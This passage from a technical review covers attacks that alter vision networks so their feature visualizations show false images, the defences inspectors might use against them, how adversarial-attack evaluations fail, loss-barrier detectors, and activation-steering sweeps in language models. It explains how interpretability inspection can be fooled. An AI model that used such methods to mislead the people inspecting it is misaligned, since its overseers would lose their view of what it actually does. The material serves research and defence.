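Another test used a weapon detector built on CLIP. The researchers represented "assault rifle" as a direction in the residual stream, built like a steering vector from 27 photographs of rifles and 500 random photographs. After about five minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics card, the visualization of this direction showed a gentoo penguin. The researchers report that the AUROC of the features they attacked changed relatively little across their experiments. The penguin had the same species and a similar pose to the one in the target photograph but was not a copy, so the network may have reused what it had already learned about penguins instead of memorizing the picture.

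A comparison with another attack suggests that the corridor matters. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduced ProxPulse, which raises a unit's activation throughout a small ball around a target image but doesn't build a route to it. When Bareeva and colleagues ran ProxPulse on the wolf spider unit at two settings, accuracy fell to 69.03 and 58.51 per cent, and similarity to the Dalmatian was 0.53 and 0.54, about the same as for the unaltered network. A false peak seems to have little effect if the optimizer never reaches it. However, the two attacks also differ in how they preserve the network's behaviour, and ProxPulse might have done better with more tuning. It did change the synthetic pictures completely in Nanfack and colleagues' own tests on AlexNet.

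### Why a tidy path is no reassurance

In the idealized attack, successive gradients point in exactly the same direction, so the path is a straight line, and the activation rises smoothly and levels off at the peak. Runs from different starting noise all converge to the same image. Someone who took these as signs of a simple, well-understood unit would trust the altered unit more than most ordinary ones. But smoothness, directness and convergence describe the function near the path, which the attacker has designed.

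The convergence proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the runs on ResNet-50 and CLIP also used Adam, limits on gradient size and random transformations. Bareeva and colleagues measured the final images, not the shapes of the paths, so the unusual directness of the real paths can only be inferred. The corridor also lies in the space of Fourier coefficients, and a path that is straight there would generally bend in pixel space.

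An earlier version of the paper tested whether changing the optimizer could defeat the attack. In a small network where the attack made the cat unit's visualization show the word "FAKE", random transformations made the cat visible again, but switching to Adam did not. Combining both with gradient clipping worked less well than transformations alone. In later experiments on much larger networks, the attack succeeded against this combination. It also carried over to MACO, which optimizes only the phases of the waves in an image. Without further fine-tuning, MACO's images of a transformer's broccoli unit looked more like sea lions, the false target, than broccoli. Changing the optimizer or the parameterization is therefore a useful way to check for accidental patterns, but it does not reliably defend against deliberate ones.

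An extremely straight path could be a warning sign. In the idealized attack, the first gradient already points toward the final image, and from a start near zero it is roughly that image multiplied by $\gamma$, in whatever coordinates the attacker used. Most units deep in a network would probably not behave this way, since their gradients change as the image develops. An inspector could compute the plain gradient at the starting noise and compare its direction with the total displacement at the end of the run. Nobody appears to have tried this. The test would also flag genuine linear units in a network's first layer, and an attacker who expected it could make the path curve.

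### Checking against photographs

Bareeva and colleagues propose a different defence, looking at the natural images that activate the unit most. The preservation loss keeps the unit's behaviour on such images roughly constant, so they should still show what the unit detects. In the earlier version of the paper, which used small networks, about 71 of the top 100 images were the same before and after the attack for a unit that detects handwritten zeros, and about 46 were the same for the cat unit. The paper reports these as overlaps of 0.55 and 0.30, where 1 would mean identical sets.

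An inspector usually has only the altered network and cannot calculate this overlap. They can still notice that the photographs show rifles while the visualization shows a penguin, provided their image collection includes rifles. The few highest-ranked images may also mislead, because the attack can substantially change which images rank highest. Bareeva and colleagues found that sampling more widely among strongly activating images often recovers the original concept.

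A mismatch between visualizations and photographs doesn't prove tampering either, because ordinary networks process the two differently in most of their layers.

An attacker can also change which natural images activate a unit most strongly. Nanfack and colleagues designed ProxPulse to change both these images and the unit's synthetic image at once, and it did so on two layers of AlexNet. However, most channels in an attacked layer ended up with the same top natural images and the same synthetic image, which an inspector would probably notice. Bareeva and colleagues also object that ProxPulse preserves the network's outputs but not its internal activations, so an attacked unit may really have started to detect something else. If so, the new natural images describe the unit correctly and don't mislead the inspector about it.

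A unit can also be studied through the connections leading into it. Nanfack and colleagues pruned a network down to the filters that mattered most for a unit's activation, and found that the remaining subnetwork was fairly robust to a ProxPulse attack on that unit. They then designed a second attack, which changed the subnetwork by lowering the ranking of those filters while keeping the unit's visualization the same.

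### Would an unusual start expose the corridor?

The attacker has to know roughly where the optimizer will start. This is easy with standard visualization software, which starts from weak random noise centred on zero, and Bareeva and colleagues centre the slingshot zone there. Geirhos and colleagues likewise assume that the inspector does not control the starting point. An inspector who does control it could start from much stronger noise, a plain colour or a photograph. The published results for Gradient Slingshots use only the standard starts, so any claim about how the attack performs from other starts is inference.

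A photograph seems the most promising starting point. The preservation loss keeps the unit's activation near its original value on ordinary images, so the early steps from a photograph of a rifle would probably strengthen the rifle. This is not guaranteed, because the loss constrains activations and not gradients, and a function's gradient can change a lot while its values barely change. Later iterates could also drift into the region from which the optimizer reaches the false peak.

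Starting from slightly unusual noise may not be enough to avoid the manipulation. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the slingshot zone had a radius of 0.01, equal to the standard deviation of the starting noise in each coordinate. With so many coordinates, virtually every random start has some values outside that radius. Real runs therefore began at least partly outside the zone used in fine-tuning, yet they still ended at something like the Dalmatian. The pull towards the false target evidently extends beyond the region where the attacker trained it, but nobody has measured how far.

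The late-switching attack on ResNet-50 succeeded from a photograph, so starting from a natural image does not always protect against manipulation. For the fooling circuit, the result would depend on when the classifier stopped labeling the iterates as photographs. The optimizer would strengthen the feathers until then. The activation would probably drop at the switch, because an image optimized for feathers is unlikely to activate a doughnut detector.

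Ordinary units can also produce different images from different starting points, because they have many local maxima. Before treating a disagreement as evidence of an attack, an inspector would need to know how much the endpoints normally vary, for example by testing an unaltered model with the same architecture. Keeping the starting points secret until the developer has handed over the weights would at least prevent the attacker from building a corridor for those points.

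## What do the paths of adversarial attacks show about a classifier?

Examining the steps of an adversarial attack is a well-established way to find out why the attack failed. It is less clear whether the steps also measure how robust the classifier is.

### The PGD update

Most of this research uses projected gradient descent (PGD), whose update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

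Here $y$ is the correct label, $f_\theta(x^t)$ is the classifier's output for the current iterate, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Because of the sign function, each pixel changes by the step size $\alpha$ unless its gradient is zero. The projection $\Pi$ then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to $\varepsilon$, the attack's budget, and keeps all pixels between 0 and 1.

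Suppose a pixel starts at 0.5, the budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.025. The pixel can take values from 0.4 to 0.6. If it is at 0.59 and its gradient is positive, the step moves it to 0.615 and the projection puts it back at 0.6. Crossing the whole range takes eight steps, so if the signs of the gradient never changed, every pixel would reach a limit by then and the path would stop. Any movement after the eighth step shows that at least one sign has changed.

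Attackers usually start at a random point in the allowed region and often repeat the run from several such points. Madry and colleagues, who proposed PGD, found that runs from many random starts reached similarly high losses. According to Durgule, they argued from this that PGD is nearly as strong as any gradient-based attack can be.

### Why a failed attack is ambiguous

An attack that changes the label proves that a misclassified image exists within the perturbation budget. If the attack fails, either no such image exists or the optimizer did not find it. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

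*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) showed that PGD and two other standard attacks had overestimated the robustness of some networks trained to resist attacks, in some cases by a large margin. The paper's attack works on networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These networks divide the input space into regions where every logit is an affine function of the pixels, so an algorithm can solve for the smallest change within a region that alters the label. The attack does this in several hundred regions near the best image found so far, instead of following the gradient of a loss.

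The endpoint of a failed attack looks the same under either explanation, because the classifier still gives the right label. The path can help show which explanation is correct.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies six faults that can make an attack fail and introduces an automatic check for each.

| Fault | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Compute the gradient at the input | Use a simple substitute for the derivative of the component responsible |
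| The loss is too noisy for the gradient to be useful | See whether the loss varies by 10% or more at 100 points very close to the input | Average the loss over random changes |
| The software returns the last iterate although an earlier one fooled the model | Check the prediction at every iterate | Return the best iterate |
| The attack has not converged | See whether the loss was still improving in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
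| The attack targets a simplified copy of the model | Test the resulting image on both the copy and the real model | Attack the complete model |
| The optimizer gets stuck where no wrong label is in reach | Remove the budget and see whether the attack still fails | Change the loss |

The last check works because an attacker with no limit on the perturbation could turn the image into a photograph of any other class. If the attack still fails, the optimizer is the cause.

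For the convergence check, Pintor and colleagues use a loss that the attacker tries to lower. Let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss in the first $i$ of $n$ steps. The check computes

$$D = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

and flags the run if $D$ is at least 1 per cent. If the best loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over 50 steps and was 1.2 after 40, then $D$ is 0.2 divided by 4.0, or 5 per cent, and the attack needs more steps.

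Only the checks for convergence and for a forgotten success use the attack's recorded path. The other checks need the final image, a separate run, or the gradient or loss around the starting image.

### What the repairs changed

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each, and repaired the faults they found.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | After repairs | Main fault |
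|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Gradients vanish through rounding |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Very noisy loss |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Loss varies from one evaluation to the next |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Only 10 steps |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% | Attack had not converged |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Attack on a model without the compression |
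| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Attack had not converged |

For k-Winners-Take-All, a network design that makes the loss change abruptly, 23 of the 100 attacks had fooled the classifier at an earlier step but not at the last one. In these cases, only the path shows that the classifier is vulnerable. Returning the best iterate instead of the last would alone have cut robust accuracy from 67 to about 44 per cent. Returning the last iterate was a common fault, found in the PGD code of four of the most widely used attack libraries.

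The original evaluation of the ensemble used a 10-step attack, and the loss was still improving for all 100 images when the attack stopped. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48 per cent to zero. Someone who looked at the loss curves could have seen that the attack had stopped too early, without knowing how the defence worked.

The choice of loss can matter even more than the number of steps. Defensive distillation trains a network to give such extreme logits that rounding destroys the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, left robust accuracy at 99 per cent with this loss. It reduced robust accuracy on the same network to zero with a loss computed directly from the logits.

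Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong, so the experiment demonstrates that the checks catch known errors. The checks did not flag PGD attacks on an undefended network or on one trained with adversarial examples, but two sound evaluations are too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

The results for six newer defences are harder to interpret. The only check that flagged them was the attack without a budget, which failed on two to ten of the ten images tested per model. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable but did not repair them, so it is unclear how far the robust accuracies, which ranged from 47 to 90 per cent, would have fallen. They also warn that passing every check does not prove that a model is robust, since a stronger attack might still succeed.

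### Later evaluation practice

Later tools have adopted some of these repairs. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations and found that coding errors kept many of them from finding better solutions or from running at all. The benchmark gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and records the best image from the whole run. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result that any attack achieved. One library's implementation of APGD scored 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, while another's scored 26 per cent. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. An attack's name is therefore not enough to identify the optimizer that produced a path.

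*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, checks for optimizer mistakes by running PGD separately at increasing budgets. Each larger budget allows every image that the smaller ones do, so the highest possible loss cannot fall as the budget grows. In 5 of 40 distinct cases, the loss PGD reached fell at some point, so PGD must have missed a better image, regardless of the model. The paper corrects for this by letting each budget reuse images found at smaller ones, and also reports the uncorrected results.

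Another common check compares PGD with an attack that doesn't use gradients. If the second attack does better, the model may be masking its gradients, which hinders gradient-based attacks without making the model robust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 81.81 per cent against Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, and 76.63 per cent against AutoAttack, a suite that relies largely on gradients. AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as expected if the gradients are informative.

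The paper also reports that robust accuracy fell with each increase in PGD steps, from 10 to 20, then 50, then 100, and treats this as another good sign. But accuracy was still falling between 50 and 100 steps, so 50 steps were not enough, and 100 may not be either.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes software that screens for gradient masking before it runs attacks that need a lot of computation. One of its tests estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. Of the configurations that the screening flagged, 92 per cent had masked gradients, but this figure does not measure how many cases the screening missed.

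### Loss curves and gradient angles

Durgule tested whether the shape of a PGD path can distinguish more robust classifiers from less robust ones. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28×28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and three networks of the same design with about 50,000 weights each. One network was trained only on ordinary images. The other two were also trained on PGD images, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other 0.2. A test image counted towards robust accuracy only if the network still classified it correctly after each of three 20-step attacks from random starts.

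| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD with a budget of 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD with a budget of 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For the path analysis, Durgule took 3,000 images that each network classified correctly and recorded one 20-step attack on each. The published curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The mean loss rose steeply for the ordinary network and much more slowly for the two robust ones, where it ended at 0.388 and 0.440. The areas under the two robust networks' loss curves differed by only about 14 per cent.

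Loss curves from attacks at one budget can fail to predict a collapse in robust accuracy at twice that budget. Durgule compares two networks with similar loss curves at a budget of 0.1. Their robust accuracies at that budget differ by only 2.3 percentage points, so similar curves are to be expected. At 0.2, the accuracies differ by almost 60 points, and Durgule concludes from this gap that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness. However, robust accuracy at 0.1 also fails to predict the collapse. Comparing loss curves from the attacks Durgule recorded at 0.2 would be a fairer test.

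The angle between successive gradients differed between the two robust networks. At the first step, its mean cosine was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2. The standard deviations across images were 0.208 and 0.300, so the gap between the means is about twice the typical spread within a network. Durgule points out that the network with less stable gradients was more robust at 0.2, and concludes that robustness does not require stable gradients.

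The result also allows a more favourable view of paths, in which the angle might contain information about larger budgets that the endpoint lacks. Measured from an attack at a budget of 0.1, the angle clearly separates two networks that have nearly equal robust accuracies at that budget but behave very differently at 0.2. Two robust networks are far too few to establish this, because the angle could reflect some other consequence of training at a larger budget. Rapidly changing gradients can also make PGD less effective, in which case the robust accuracy of the network trained at 0.2 may be an overestimate. Durgule suggests testing the networks with AutoAttack, which would help determine whether it is.

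### Steps to failure

Durgule considers the number of steps to failure the clearest of the path measures. The ordinary network usually failed at the first update. The network trained at 0.1 failed early on some images but withstood many steps on others, and the network trained at 0.2 withstood the whole attack on many images.

Much of this restates the endpoint. Let $S(t)$ be the share of images that the network still classifies correctly at every step up to $t$. A histogram of steps to failure shows how much $S$ drops at each step, plus the survivors, $S(20)$. Apart from images that fail and later recover, $S(20)$ is the robust accuracy among images that the network classified correctly to begin with. From the accuracies in the table, one can estimate it for the networks trained at 0.1 and 0.2 respectively:

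$$\frac{0.7298}{0.8602} \approx 85\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.7526}{0.8443} \approx 89\%$$

The survival rate was probably a little higher in the recorded runs, because each image underwent one attack instead of three. So most images survived in both robust networks, and the scattered failures in the network trained at 0.1 can involve only about 15 per cent of its images. The two histograms should look more alike than Durgule's description suggests.

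The path adds the values $S(1)$ to $S(19)$ to the endpoint, $S(20)$. These are roughly the robust accuracies that shorter attacks with the same step size would have produced. They would be valuable if, among networks with the same $S(20)$, they predicted something else, such as accuracy at a larger budget or against a different attack. Durgule's study did not test this.

Other researchers have estimated how close an image is to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes, by counting the steps an attack needs to succeed. GAIRAT, an adversarial training method, gives more weight to images that the classifier gets wrong after fewer steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that this count can be unreliable. On one image, the loss under PGD almost stopped rising at step 14, and the attack had still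 not succeeded after all 50 steps. When they added momentum and a search for the best step size, the attack succeeded at step 15 on the same image and network.

The step count is also a coarse measure of how close an image is to the boundary. With a common limit of 10 steps, the images that reach the limit include both safe ones and some that are close to the boundary. GAIRAT improved robustness against PGD, but it did much worse than ordinary adversarial training against an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Wang and colleagues attribute this weakness mainly to the unreliable step counts.

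They propose using the classifier's probabilities instead:

$$\text{margin} = p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j$$

The margin is the probability of the correct label minus that of the runner-up, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a margin of 0.2. It can be computed on the original image, which takes one forward pass and no attack, or on the attacked image. Wang and colleagues call both versions independent of the path, but the second still depends on which endpoint the attack reaches. In their experiments, training with margins as weights outperformed earlier weighting methods, including GAIRAT.

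Another alternative to counting steps is to vary the budget. Cinà and colleagues describe curves that plot robust accuracy against the budget. A budget of 0.1 sets the same limit for every attack, whereas the effect of ten steps can vary greatly with the step size. In Durgule's experiment, attacks at just one additional budget revealed the difference between the two robust networks.

### Loss barriers between images

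A path to an adversarial image can be fixed in advance instead of following the attack's steps. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) drew straight lines between pairs of images and measured the loss along them.

Vrabel and colleagues start with two images, $A$ and $C$, that the network confidently assigns to the same class, such as two photographs of jackfruit. They gradually blend one into the other and compute the cross-entropy loss for that class at each point. The loss usually rises and then falls, and this rise is called the loss barrier. They report the highest loss on the line between the images and how far it exceeds the higher of the two original images' losses.

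To bypass a barrier, they take the blend with the highest loss, $B$, and run an optimizer for 1,024 steps to lower its loss. The optimizer may only move at right angles to the line from $A$ to $C$, and penalties keep the image close to $B$ and free of fine noise. This produces a new image, $B'$, and a route made of two straight lines, from $A$ to $B'$ and from $B'$ to $C$. If the loss on either line rises above 0.001, they repeat the procedure on that line. They eventually found a low-loss route in every example they tested, and they call the existence of such routes input space mode connectivity.

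$B'$ looks almost identical to the blended image $B$. In the jackfruit example from Vrabel and colleagues, no pixel changes by more than about 5 per cent of the image's maximum value. They note that the search for $B'$ resembles the search for an adversarial example. It is in effect an attack on $B$, with the shared class as the target. Finding a low-loss route therefore partly shows again that very small changes can make a classifier give an image a chosen label.

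Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, found similar connections between two successful attacks on the same photograph. They ran PGD from two random starts, joined the two perturbations with a curve, and optimized the curve's shape to keep the loss high. Between the endpoints, 99.9 to 100 per cent of the points tested on these curves still fooled the classifier. The two attacks therefore seem to have reached one connected region of misclassified images rather than separate weaknesses. The intermediate points also worked better on other images than the endpoints did. Because the curves were themselves optimized, they show that a connecting path exists but not that PGD would follow it.

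The height of the barrier on the original straight line is more informative than the existence of a path around it. Vrabel and colleagues used the GoogLeNet classifier to compare 5,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs with 5,000 pairs that each contained a photograph and an adversarial image for the same class.

| Pair | Mean highest loss | Median highest loss | Mean gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
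| Two photographs | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Photograph and adversarial image | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

The median highest loss along a path between two photographs corresponds to a probability of about 17 per cent for the class they share, compared with about 0.25 per cent along a path between a photograph and an adversarial image.

The adversarial images started as photographs of a different class, which may account for much of the difference. In one example, $A$ is a golf ball and the other image is a revolver with a faint pattern that makes the network label it a golf ball. Halfway along the line between them, the revolver is still visible, but both it and the pattern that disguised it are at half strength. A high loss there may only mean that the weakened pattern no longer works. Vrabel and colleagues' related explanation is that adversarial images lie near the edge of the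 region the network assigns to the class, because they come from another class. Measuring the barrier between the golf ball and the unaltered revolver would show how much of the barrier comes from the difference in content.

### Detecting attacks from the barrier

Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. It draws a line from the tested image to a reference image of the class that the network predicts. A simple classifier then uses the loss curve and the sorted logits to label the image as adversarial or not. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of the best of five earlier detectors, for five attacks on a VGG-16 network. FGSM is a one-step attack that uses the sign of the gradient, and BIM repeats it in small steps.

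| Attack | CIFAR-10, barrier | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-100, barrier | CIFAR-100, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

The barrier method does best on the Carlini–Wagner attack and on DeepFool for CIFAR-10, but an older detector beats it on DeepFool for CIFAR-100. It does worst on FGSM, the simplest attack. Vrabel and colleagues explain that FGSM, BIM and PGD, in the form used here, only push the image away from the correct class, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also move it towards a particular wrong class. This makes the barrier to a reference image of that wrong class more distinct. The comparison slightly favours the older detectors because they could use different settings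 for each attack, while the barrier method used one classifier for all five.

None of these attacks tried to avoid detection, so the results in the table apply to attackers who do not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could look for an image that both fools the classifier and has a low barrier to the reference image. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the published version of the paper that such an attack might succeed. They did not test one, because gradients cannot pass through their detector, which is not differentiable. Being non-differentiable does not in itself protect the detector, since the attack on the JPEG defence worked once Pintor and colleagues substituted a differentiable step. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes an attack on other detectors that accounted for both the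 classifier and the detector. It reduced accuracy to zero against four leading detection defences without a single detection.

### Connections in untrained networks

Low-loss paths also exist in untrained networks. Vrabel and colleagues took a ResNet18 with random weights and optimized two images from noise until the network confidently assigned both to the same class. The straight line between the images crossed a loss barrier, but two rounds of the bypass procedure produced a path of four straight segments with a loss below 0.001 everywhere.

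They suggest that this follows from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. One can divide the input space into tiny cubes and label each with the network's approximate output there. For a colour image of 32×32 pixels, the space has 3,072 dimensions, so each cube shares a face with 6,144 others. Even if only 1 per cent of those neighbours have the same label, each cube has about 61 matching neighbours. Percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed cells join into clusters, predicts that nearly all cubes with the same label are then connected.

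The argument assumes that the labels of neighbouring cubes are independent, which is false for neural networks. Vrabel and colleagues therefore call the result a conjecture. They expect the real correlations to make connections more likely, since nearby inputs tend to give similar outputs.

If an untrained network has such routes too, finding one in a trained network is not evidence that the network has learned what two jackfruit photographs have in common. Training might still affect the barrier on the straight line. Vrabel and colleagues tracked this barrier during training, using pairs of synthetic images that they optimized anew for the network at each stage. The average barrier fell early in training and then levelled off, while the variation between pairs began to grow. This suggests that training lowers the barrier, at least at first. But the images changed along with the network,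 which may explain part of the fall.

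## What does changing the strength of steering step by step show?

A steering sweep follows a fixed path, so an optimizer's step size, momentum and random draws don't affect its shape. The shape still depends on the choice of vector, the layer where the vector is added, and the quantity plotted against strength.

### Building the vector

The usual steering vector is the difference of means introduced earlier. If $P$ is the set of texts that express a concept, $N$ the set that do not, and $h_j$ the activation for text $j$ at one layer, then

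$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_j - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The texts in $P$ give $(3,1)$ and $(5,1)$, and those in $N$ give $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$. The averages are $(4,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so $v = (3,0)$. Steering the activation $(1,2)$ moves it to $(4,2)$ at strength 1 and to $(7,2)$ at strength 2, which is further along $v$ than the activation from any text in $P$.

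Taimeskhanov and colleagues use 500 texts in each set, average the activations over all the tokens in a text, and add the vector at every position of the prompt. For $N$ they use either texts about the opposite concept or texts that the model writes from an empty prompt. The same concept can therefore have two different vectors, which give two different lines through activation space.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried several steering strengths at different layers. Steering restored honesty best around layer 26 and compassion best at layer 29. Beyond layer 30, strong steering towards compassion severely damaged the text's coherence.

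### Why a token can rise and then fall

Suppose a model chooses between three tokens, and steering at strength $\alpha$ gives them logits of $2$, $\alpha$ and $2\alpha - 4$. Softmax turns these into probabilities:

| Strength | First token | Middle token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.879 |

The middle token's probability peaks at a steering strength of 3 and then falls back to where it started, although all three logits change linearly with strength. A sweep can therefore show a peak even if the model has no hidden threshold.

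If $s_k$ is the slope of token $k$'s logit, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_k = s_k - \sum_j p_j s_j$$

A token gains probability as long as its slope is above the average slope, weighted by the current probabilities. The slopes here are 0, 1 and 2. As the strength increases, probability moves to tokens with higher slopes, so the average always rises. The token with the highest slope therefore always gains probability, and the one with the lowest always loses it. Every other token has exactly one peak, where the average reaches its slope, so tokens with lower slopes peak earlier. Some of these peaks lie at negative strengths, so those tokens only decline in a sweep that starts at zero.

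Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same pattern occurs in a simplified language model. Each context has its own activation, which training can adjust freely, and a single linear map turns activations into logits. The vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. Token $z$ follows contexts of its own concept with probability $a_z$ and all other contexts with a lower probability $b_z$. The proof assumes that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

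In this model, the slope of a token's logit equals its average log-probability after the contexts in $P$ minus its average log-probability after those in $N$, plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. Leaving out the constant, a token of the target concept has a slope of $\log(a_z/b_z)$, which is always positive. For example, the slope is about 1.39 when $a_z = 0.20$ and $b_z = 0.05$. Tokens of other concepts have slopes of zero or less. Every target token therefore has a larger slope than every off-target token, so off-target tokens peak earlier and begin to fade while the target tokens are still rising. The exact position of each peak varies with the prompt.

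The total probability of the target concept rises with steering strength without peaking. If the middle and third tokens in the example both belong to the target concept, their combined probability is 0.121 at strength 0, 0.788 at 3 and 0.998 at 6. The theorem gives an S-shaped curve, which may not be exactly logistic because the concept's log-odds need not rise linearly.

A third result concerns the cost of steering. For small strengths, the cross-entropy on the training data rises by approximately

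$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \, \mathrm{Var}_j(s)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(s)$ is the variance of the slopes under the model's predictions for that context. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven real models, from a one-layer network with 9 million weights to a version of Qwen 3 with 8 billion weights. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

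Unlike the simplified model, real models have many nonlinear layers and a normalization step that rescales activations. At very high strengths, the steering vector is much larger than the rest of the activation, and normalization keeps the result bounded, so the logits approach a limit that depends on the vector but not on the prompt. When a model was steered towards mathematics at a strength of 200, its ten most likely next tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Results at the highest strengths are therefore much better evidence about the vector than about how the model would have handled the prompt.

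As steering got stronger, most of the plotted tokens rose in probability and then fell, and a few rose throughout. The researchers picked these tokens from the eight most likely at strength 200, so the plots don't show what share of the whole vocabulary has a peak. When they steered early layers, the tokens that peaked or dominated were less often related to the concept. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, formed a U around zero strength and levelled off at high strengths, as predicted.

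The prediction of an S-shaped curve for the target concept held less reliably, and the researchers describe it as "more often true than false". To estimate the concept's probability, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. When they steered the smaller Gemma 3 model towards evil, for example, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came mostly from the judge wrongly counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of it.

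### A peak or a steady rise?

Two other studies seem to disagree about the shape of the curve. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and impressions of public figures. They used coefficients from 1 to 20 at layer 15. Expression of the trait usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily to near zero at the highest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, kept improving with stronger steering.

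In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) instead reports monotonic curves for nine models with up to 3 billion weights. The sweeps used five strengths from 0.005 to 0.05. Jeong marks three points on each curve: a flip point where the emotion of the text changes, a sweet spot, and a collapse point where the text becomes incoherent. When GPT-2 was steered from aggressive to calm, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and increased the probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527, according to an outside emotion classifier.

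The range of strengths could explain part of the difference. In the three-token example, the middle token rises steadily in a sweep from 0 to 3 but peaks in a sweep from 0 to 6. The two studies also measure strength on different scales. Bas and Novak multiply the difference of means by the coefficient and add the result at one layer. Jeong adds a vector at every layer, whose length is 0.5 to 5 per cent of the activation's. In a network of 28 layers, additions of 5 per cent could sum to 1.4 times the activation's length if that length stayed the same. On GPT-2 the text was still fairly normal at the top of the range, so that sweep may have stopped before any decline.

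The choice of measure probably matters more. One of Jeong's measures, how far the activation extends along the emotion vector, rises almost automatically as more of that vector is added. An emotion classifier may also give a high score to text that no longer makes sense, such as the outputs under strong steering that just repeated the word "contentment". Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 100 against a description of the trait, and such a judge is likely to mark down an unreadable answer. By contrast, Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to count any word linked to the concept even if the text made no sense, which favours a curve that never comes down.

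So the two studies may well have observed the same thing. Jeong also found that strong steering ruined the text in several models. On the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 14.9 at the lowest strength to 1,869.8 at the highest. But perplexity can mislead. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B, it fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because endless repetition is easy to predict. Scoring the same answers with both an emotion classifier and a trait judge would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

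The position of the peak can change for the same model, even within one study. When Bas and Novak built the vector for a vegan persona from more examples, the best coefficient increased. They also found essentially no relationship between the separation of a behaviour's positive and negative examples and how easy the behaviour was to steer (a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours).

### A logistic curve by construction

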